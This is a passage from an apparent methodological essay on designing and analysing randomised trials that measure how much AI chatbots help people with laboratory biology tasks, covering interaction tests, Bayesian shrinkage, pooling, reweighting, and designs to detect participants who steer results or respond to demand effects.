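Higher reasoning scores predicted success with almost the same odds ratio in both arms (1.95 and 1.84), and the correct test, which compares the two ratios directly, gave the P-value of 0.90. A reader might still make the common error of concluding that AI makes reasoning ability less important, because the association was significant in the control arm (P = 0.020) but not in the AI arm (P = 0.075). Data Colada lists this inference among the bad reasons why so many studies claim to have found interactions.

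Hong and colleagues did not report testing whether uplift varied with attitudes to AI. Such a test would have been hard to interpret, because participants took the survey after being assigned to an arm and the sample contained few sceptics. Overall acceptance of language models averaged about 3.9 out of 5 in each arm, with a standard deviation of 0.6 or 0.7. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about a dozen participants scored below the midpoint of the scale.

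### Registering one main test

A trial with six belief questions and five tasks has 30 interactions to test. If belief made no difference to uplift and the tests were independent, there would be a 79% chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level. Answers to the six questions will be correlated, which lowers that chance, but analysts can raise it through their choice of where to split the belief scores, which covariates to include and whether to measure uplift in percentage points or odds. The post on Gelman's blog describes interactions as an escape route for researchers who haven't found a main effect.

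Researchers should therefore register one main test before they see the results, such as "Uplift in cell culture, in percentage points, will increase with the uplift participants expect for themselves, entered as a continuous score, in a model that includes arm × laboratory experience and arm × previous AI use." They can report every other combination as exploratory. Hong and colleagues called even their registered tests for experience and reasoning exploratory, which is sensible given the tests' limited precision.

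*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. This would raise the smallest difference that a trial with 153 participants could detect with 80% power from 45 points to 59. The paper also favours reporting estimates with intervals over classifying results as significant or not. That advice is more useful here because few uplift trials could meet even the usual threshold.

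### Shrinkage and pooling

A Bayesian analysis combines the trial's data with a *prior*, a statement of which values were plausible beforehand. This pulls extreme estimates towards more plausible ones, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. Suppose a trial of 153 people finds that uplift is 30 points higher among the worried than among sceptics, with a standard error of 13.9. The usual 95% interval runs from 3 to 57 points, so the result is significant. If the researchers had thought beforehand that such differences were centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combined estimate is

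30 × 10² ÷ (10² + 13.9²) = 10 points

and the interval runs from −6 to 26. The result now looks like a weak hint.

The estimate depends heavily on the prior, so the researchers have to justify it. Gelman and colleagues suggest starting with the effect on someone for whom everything works as intended, halving it to allow for ordinary conditions, and halving it again because about half of people may not respond at all. They devised this rule for average treatment effects, but similar reasoning could apply to steering. If a determined participant could shift her own arm's success rate by 20 points, ordinary conditions might reduce that to 10. If half of the participants with a stake never act on it, the average shift among all those with a stake would then be about 5 points.

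*Hierarchical models* estimate part of the prior from the data. They assume that the uplifts in several groups or tasks come from a common distribution, estimate that distribution, and pull each uplift estimate towards the average, most strongly where there is least data. Hong and colleagues used such a model to combine their five tasks. On the core sequence, the AI arm's success rate was 0.79 times the control arm's, but the model estimated a ratio of 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). The model's estimate was higher because only nine people had completed the sequence and the AI arm had done better on most of the individual tasks.

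Researchers could use the same model for belief groups as for tasks, but it assumes that the groups resemble one another, which may not be true. If five campaigners in a trial of 150 were deliberately failing, the model would attribute their unusual results mostly to noise and pull them towards everyone else's. For small groups with a strong stake in the outcome, researchers should look at the raw results as well as the shrunken estimates.

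Pooling several trials is the most realistic way to get enough participants. Fifteen trials of 153 people would have 80% power to detect a difference of 10 points between worried and sceptical participants if the true difference was the same in every trial. If it varied between trials with a standard deviation of 8 points, the smallest average difference they could detect with the same power would be nearly 12 points. That variation is difficult to estimate because most of the apparent variation between trials is noise. *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis* recommends informative priors for it, which keep researchers from overestimating how much the difference varies.

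To pool trials, researchers need to ask the same belief questions before assignment in each one and measure results on the same scale. They should then estimate *g* within each trial and combine the estimates. Comparing the overall uplift in a trial of worried biologists with that in a trial of sceptical engineers would mix up differences in belief with differences in the task, the AI model and everything else. If worried participants are better trained in every trial, pooling fifteen trials will make the estimate of *g* more precise but won't remove the bias this causes.

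Some researchers may prefer to use software to find the groups in which uplift differs. A *causal forest* averages the results of many decision trees, each of which repeatedly divides participants by their characteristics to find differences in uplift. To avoid mistaking noise for patterns, each tree typically uses half of its data to choose the divisions and the other half to estimate the uplifts. With 153 participants, about 76 remain for estimation. Three rounds of division split them into eight groups of nine or ten people, with about five in each arm, so the estimated uplift for each group has a margin of error of more than 50 points. Averaging many trees smooths the estimates but doesn't make up for the small sample. The method suits online trials with thousands of participants, but it too can only show where uplift differs, not that belief causes the difference.

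### From participants to the people of concern

The people who enrol in a trial may hold different beliefs from those who might misuse AI. If uplift varies with belief, researchers can estimate it separately at each level and weight the results by how common each level is in the population of concern. In an invented trial of 600 people, participants who expected more from AI gained more from it:

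| Expected uplift | Measured uplift | Share of participants | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 points | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Medium | 10 points | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| High | 16 points | 50% | 20% | 70% |

The trial's average is 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 16 = 11.8 points. The weighted uplift is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 16 = 8.2 points for population A, which is mostly sceptical about AI's usefulness, and 13.6 points for population B.

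Nobody has surveyed would-be attackers, so the weights are guesses. Population B may better represent people who turn to a chatbot to do harm, since they presumably expect it to help. Researchers can publish results for several sets of weights, all of which will fall between 4 and 16. A developer interested in the worst case might use the 16 directly. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise because it relies more on groups with few participants. For population A, the margin of error grows from about 7 points to 9.

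Weighting by belief alone can still mislead if something else causes the difference in uplift. In the example with laboratory training, worried participants gained 6 points, but only because most of them were trained. A population of worried people without training would gain 14 points. The weights therefore have to cover expertise and previous AI use as well as belief, and they cannot represent kinds of people who were not in the trial. Zhang and colleagues recruited several types of novices, from science students to experienced testers of AI systems, to represent different threats. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state the population, task, setting and AI system to which each trial's findings apply.

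Researchers can reasonably assume that attackers share participants' expectations of uplift, but not their stake in the study's result, because attackers have no study to influence. Researchers should therefore estimate what the uplift would be if no participant had a stake in the result, rather than weight the sample to match the population's opinions about AI policy.

In the mostly alarmed version of the three-group trial, the measured uplift was 14.6 points. Reweighting it to a population evenly divided between alarmed people and sceptics gives 9.2, but that figure still includes the effects of steering by both groups. The figure we need is the uplift among neutral participants, which was 10 points. Only 20% of the sample was neutral, so in a trial of 153 people the margin of error for that group would be about 30 points. Fitting the interaction model to everyone and estimating the uplift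 at zero stake narrows the margin to about 18 points. This gives 9.4, which is slightly off because the true relationship is not quite linear. Both approaches assume that participants without a stake show how the others would have performed in good faith, which is doubtful when the neutral participants are students and the rest are specialists.

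## Testing whether expectations or steering moved the result

If people who expect a lot from AI gain more from using it, the cause could be their expectations or their greater skill with it. Questionnaires and regressions can't show which, but researchers can separate the two explanations by changing people's expectations at random. If they flip a coin to decide whether each person reads encouraging news about AI, the two groups will be equally skilled on average. Any difference in uplift between the groups then comes from the news or from chance.

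No published uplift trial is known to have tested whether expectations or steering moved its result, so the designs below are proposals, and the success rates in the examples are invented.

### Two truthful briefings

Researchers could randomly assign participants to the AI arm or the control arm and, independently, to one of two short, accurate briefings. One briefing would describe Zhang and colleagues' trial, in which novices with AI were far more accurate on biology tasks than novices without it. The other would describe Hong and colleagues' trial, in which people with AI were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks. Participants would answer the questions about their beliefs, read their briefing, and only then learn which arm they were in.

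| Briefing | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with a large uplift | 22% | 38% | 16 |
| Trial with no clear uplift | 26% | 34% | 8 |

The encouraging briefing adds 8 points to the uplift. Half of that comes from higher success in the AI arm, where people may have persisted longer with the chatbot, and half from lower success in the control arm, where they may have felt they were missing out. Researchers should report all four success rates, because better training in using AI might reduce the first effect but would not reduce the second.

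The difficulty is precision. With *n* people in each of the four cells and success near 30%, the standard error of the difference between the two uplifts is

√(4 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ *n*)

With 50 people per cell, the standard error of the 8-point difference is about 13 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −17 to 33. Reducing the standard error to 4 points would take about 525 people per cell, or 2,100 in all. Even then, a true difference of 8 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 1,030 people per cell.

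Nobody will run that experiment in a laboratory for eight weeks. Each of Active Site's participants had up to 156 hours of sessions, so 2,100 people would need more than 300,000 hours. A cheap proxy task, such as an hour of harmless troubleshooting questions on a computer, with a real chatbot for the AI arm, is far more realistic. Asking each person several questions makes the scores less noisy. If everyone answers 20 questions, and any two answers from the same person correlate at 0.2, the variance of a person's average score is 24% of the variance of a single answer (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 20). About 126 people per cell would give the same 4-point standard error.

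An hour-long proxy task is long enough for people to trust the AI too much or too little, which the sham-AI experiments could not test, but too short to show whether control participants become demoralised in the fifth week of a study. A null result on such a task would therefore be more reassuring about reliance on the AI than about demoralisation.

The second briefing should describe what happened in Hong and colleagues' trial without concluding that AI doesn't help, because the result was too imprecise to establish that. Neither briefing should mention which kinds of question AI is good at, because participants could use that as advice, and the experiment would then measure the effect of the advice as well as the effect of the expectation. Because each briefing withholds a relevant result, an ethics board should approve the omission, and all participants should read both briefings afterwards.

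Researchers should also check that the briefings worked by asking participants how much uplift they expect, after the briefing but before they learn which arm they are in. Suppose the encouraging briefing raises expected uplift by 20 points and measured uplift by 8 points compared with the other briefing. Each extra point of expected uplift adds 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4 points to measured uplift. If participants in a full-sized trial expected 10 points more uplift than the public does, their optimism might have added about 4 points to its result. The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the effect carries over from the proxy to the real task. The calculation also assumes that the briefings affect performance only through expected uplift, and that the effect is proportional to the change in expected uplift.

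### Telling participants what the researchers expect

A briefing about a successful trial may also suggest that the researchers hope for another success. Some participants might then work harder to please them, which would be a demand effect, not an expectancy effect. De Quidt and colleagues devised a way to bound the size of demand effects, and used it to obtain the average of 0.13 standard deviations cited earlier.

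They begin by showing why random assignment does not remove the problem:

observed effect = true effect + demand effect in the treatment group − demand effect in the control group

The two demand effects cancel only if they are equal. In an uplift trial they may well differ, because participants with the AI may guess they are supposed to do well, and participants without it may guess they are supposed to struggle.

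Researchers can address this by replacing these private guesses with explicit messages that push participants in known directions. In each arm, researchers tell a random half of the participants that they expect people who read these instructions to do better than they normally would, and tell the other half that they expect them to do worse. De Quidt and colleagues referred to "people who read these instructions" so that the messages wouldn't be deceptive, since a researcher can honestly expect each message to shift its own readers' performance in the stated direction.

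| Message | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Better than normal" | 22% | 33% |
| "Worse than normal" | 19% | 28% |

The lowest plausible uplift is the result for AI participants who read the "worse" message minus the result for control participants who read the "better" one, or 28 − 22 = 6 points. The highest is the result for AI participants who read the "better" message minus the result for control participants who read the "worse" one, or 33 − 19 = 14 points. If the method's assumptions hold, the uplift without any demand effect lies between 6 and 14 points, apart from chance error. With 50 people per cell, each end of that range has a standard error of about 9 points.

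The method assumes that the messages push people in the stated direction on average, that they are at least as strong as any hints participants already pick up from the study, and that they change nothing else, such as how participants understand the task. De Quidt and colleagues were able to test the first assumption by having people play a simple economic game twice, the second time after an explicit request to choose a higher or lower amount. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not move and 5% did the opposite. A few of these "defiers" do little harm, but a large number would make the limits meaningless.

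Their experiment on effort is the closest to an uplift trial. Participants pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, some for a small payment per point and some for nothing. With messages about what the researchers expected, the effect of payment was between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations. With a stronger message, which told participants that they would "do us a favor" by working more or less, the range widened to between 0.23 and 1.21. Unpaid participants responded to the stronger message about 3.5 times as much as paid ones. This gives some support to paying participants for success, although the milder message produced no such pattern.

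In an uplift trial, the milder message seems strong enough for undergraduates with no opinion about the result. But telling people they are expected to do badly would spoil a trial meant to measure good-faith uplift. Researchers can avoid this by collecting the main results first, then adding the messages to a few extra questions. De Quidt and colleagues got similar answers whether they gave the messages to separate groups or to people who had already done the task once.

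The method is much less convincing for experts with a stake in the result. It addresses participants who want to please the researcher, and de Quidt and colleagues mention participants' own preferences about the findings only as a separate worry. An engineer who wants AI to look harmless may not care what the researchers expect, or may do the opposite of what they ask if he thinks they hope for a large uplift.

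Steering for a cause requires a different test, which removes the opportunity to influence the result instead of the motive. In some randomly chosen sessions, researchers could announce that the work will not count towards the published uplift figure and will only help them check their methods, and then keep that promise. Participants who want to influence the figure would have no reason to hold back in those sessions. Everyone may relax a little when the work doesn't count, so evidence of steering would be a change in uplift that appears only among participants with a stake in the result. Detecting this would take even more data than the briefing experiment, and nobody is known to have tried it.

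### Hiding which model participants have

Giving two AI arms the same plain chat window and hiding the models' names, as suggested earlier, largely keeps reputation out of the comparison between the models. This design needs only two groups, fewer than the other designs. With 200 people and success near 30%, the difference between the models has a standard error of about 6 points, half that of the briefing experiment. To measure the effect of reputation, researchers can also tell a random half of each group the model's real name. If the new model leads by 8 points when participants know the names and by 4 when they don't, reputation accounts for 4 points. That comparison uses four cells, as the briefing experiment does, so its standard error is again 13 points.

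The design has two drawbacks. First, each participant has to use a single model. In the studies by Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, participants could switch between named models from several companies, as real users can. A blinded trial would lose the benefit of checking one model against another. Second, the design does not measure uplift over working without AI. Using a very weak model as a placebo would not solve this, because participants would soon notice and its bad advice could make them do worse than people with only a search engine. For a developer deciding whether a new model is more dangerous than one already on sale, though, the difference between the two models may be the more useful figure.

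### Letting some participants choose their arm

Medical researchers have another design for studying the effects of getting a preferred treatment. *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials* (Walter, Turner and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial with two random draws. The first assigns each participant to a choice group or a random group. People in the choice group pick their own treatment if they have a preference, and the second draw assigns treatments to everyone else.

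Because chance decides who gets to choose, both groups should contain the same mix of preferences. Researchers can then work out results that they never observe directly. Suppose that 60% of the choice group pick the AI and 34% of them succeed, while the other 40% decline it and 23% of them succeed. In the random group, 30% succeed with AI and 20% without. The 20% is an average over people who wanted the AI and people who didn't, so the success rate of those who wanted it and went without must be

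(20 − 0.4 × 23) ÷ 0.6 = 18%

In the same way, people who did not want the AI but got it must have succeeded (30 − 0.6 × 34) ÷ 0.4 = 24% of the time. The uplift is therefore 34 − 18 = 16 points among people who wanted the AI and 24 − 23 = 1 point among the rest.

*A scoping review on two-stage randomized preference trial* notes that, in trials without blinding, people who get the treatment they did not want may drop out more and follow instructions less. *Taking a chance*, which compares several preference designs, describes a weight-loss trial in which preferences affected weight, cholesterol, glucose and insulin. These are objective measurements, so scoring an uplift trial with laboratory instruments might not protect it from the effects of disappointment.

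But the design cannot show that preference caused the difference. People who choose the AI may be better at using it, which is the same problem as with measured expectations. The design also needs many participants to give a precise estimate. With 200 people divided equally between the two groups, the difference between 16 points and 1 would have a standard error of about 27 points. If the researchers instead asked all 200 which arm they would prefer and then randomised everyone, the standard error would be about 13 points.

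The main advantage of a real choice is that it may show participants' true preferences better than an answer on a form. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) criticises earlier survey-based designs for ignoring the possibility that stated and true preferences differ. In an uplift trial, even a real choice could be strategic, since someone who wanted AI to look useless could choose the AI arm and fail on purpose.

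| Design | What it estimates | Standard error with 200 people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two briefings | How much expectation changes the uplift | 13 points | Does not test for steering by people with a stake |
| Messages about what researchers expect | A range for the uplift without demand effects | 9 points at each end | Assumes that most people comply |
| Hidden model names | The difference between two models without their reputations | 6 points | No comparison with working without AI |
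| Choice of arm | How uplift differs between people who want AI and people who don't | 27 points | Preference may not be the cause |

For most research teams, the best combination is probably to hide the models' names whenever a trial compares models, and to run a separate briefing experiment on a proxy task. A choice group makes sense only if the researchers want to know what happens when people decide for themselves whether to use AI.

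### What records of effort can reveal

Trials already collect much behavioural data that researchers could use to look for steering. In the Active Site trial, software recorded which applications participants used and for how long, and the researchers had attendance records, chat logs and search histories. Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best guess at regular intervals while they worked. A participant who guesses correctly and then submits a wrong answer may have changed her mind, but several such cases among people with a stake in the result would be worth investigating.

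Hours worked and attendance mean the same thing in both arms, but some of the other records do not. Prompts exist only in the AI arm, and control participants naturally run more searches because they have no AI to ask. The number of attempts is also ambiguous. The median number of attempts needed to succeed at cell culture was four in Active Site's control arm and three in its AI arm, which could mean that control participants were more persistent or that they made more mistakes.

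The control arm is a good place to start, because the quality of the AI's answers cannot affect how hard people work there. Suppose that participants who said before assignment that they hoped for a large uplift work 110 hours in the control arm, while those who hoped for a small one work 130. Steering could explain this gap, but the first group might also have worked less because they were mostly specialists with demanding jobs, had more experience and finished sooner, or were more disappointed not to have the AI.

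Comparing the arms rules out some of these explanations. Specialists with demanding jobs should work fewer hours in both arms. If participants hoping for a large uplift work *more* than the others when they have the AI, say 135 hours against 120, a busy schedule cannot be the reason. Disappointment still could be, because people who badly wanted the AI may be discouraged without it and enthusiastic with it. Asking participants before assignment which arm they would prefer helps to separate disappointment from steering, though the two may often occur together.

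Active Site's published records show little sign that the control arm gave up. Twelve of its 76 members left early or missed too many sessions, compared with 13 of 77 in the AI arm. On a standard workload questionnaire, participants in both arms reported similar effort and frustration throughout. Attendance is better evidence than the questionnaire, since people may not admit to slacking, but someone can attend every session and do very little. Both measures are also averages for whole arms, which could hide a few people steering in opposite directions.

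Over the eight weeks, participants in the AI arm used anywhere from almost no tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) to 1.4 million. Heavier use did not significantly predict success at cell culture, the only task for which the researchers tested this. Hong and colleagues see the data as evidence against a simple relationship in which more use brings more benefit.

Each extra standard deviation of AI use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73. From the AI arm's success rate of 69%, that would be a rise to about 75%, with an interval from 61% to 86%. People also use a chatbot more when they are stuck, which could hide a real benefit. The finding therefore does not show that a sceptic who ignored the AI would have done just as well as one who used it. Light use also does not show that a participant was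 trying to steer the result, since someone with no stake in it may ask the AI little because she finds videos more helpful.

Crude sabotage is easier to detect on questions with two possible answers. A person who knows nothing should get about half of them right, so someone who scores far below half probably knew many of the answers and avoided them. On 40 such questions, the chance of getting 12 or fewer right by guessing is less than 1%. In a trial of 1,000 people who were all guessing, about eight would score that low by chance, and misleading questions or bad advice from the AI could produce more low scores. A careful saboteur who answered at random would avoid detection.

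### Why low-effort participants should stay in the analysis

Excluding participants who hardly tried can create a larger bias than the one it is meant to correct, because the arm people are in affects how long they work. Suppose each arm has 100 people, 20 succeed in the control arm and 30 succeed in the AI arm, and the researchers exclude anyone who worked less than 20 hours. This removes 20 people from the control arm who gave up without succeeding, and 10 people from the AI arm who finished quickly because the AI was so helpful. The success rate is then 25% in the control arm and 22% in the AI arm, so AI appears to make success less likely.

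| | Control arm | AI arm | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 10 |
| After excluding "low effort" | 20 of 80 (25%) | 20 of 90 (22%) | −3 |

In this example, a real uplift of 10 points appears as a small negative one, although nobody was steering. Active Site's secondary analysis, which included only people who attended nearly every session or completed all five tasks early, avoided part of this problem. A committee that did not know which arm each participant was in decided who qualified. The analysis is still open to the bias from uneven drop-out described earlier.

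The main analysis should therefore include everyone. Researchers can report a second analysis that excludes low-effort participants under a rule registered in advance, and show how many people the rule removes from each arm and how many of those had succeeded. Researchers who want to exclude people who won't try should do so before assignment, for example by giving all applicants an hour of dull but easy laboratory preparation and inviting back only those who complete it. The comparison stays fair because the arm cannot have influenced who passes. An applicant who plans to steer could still pass, because she has no reason to hold back until she knows her arm.
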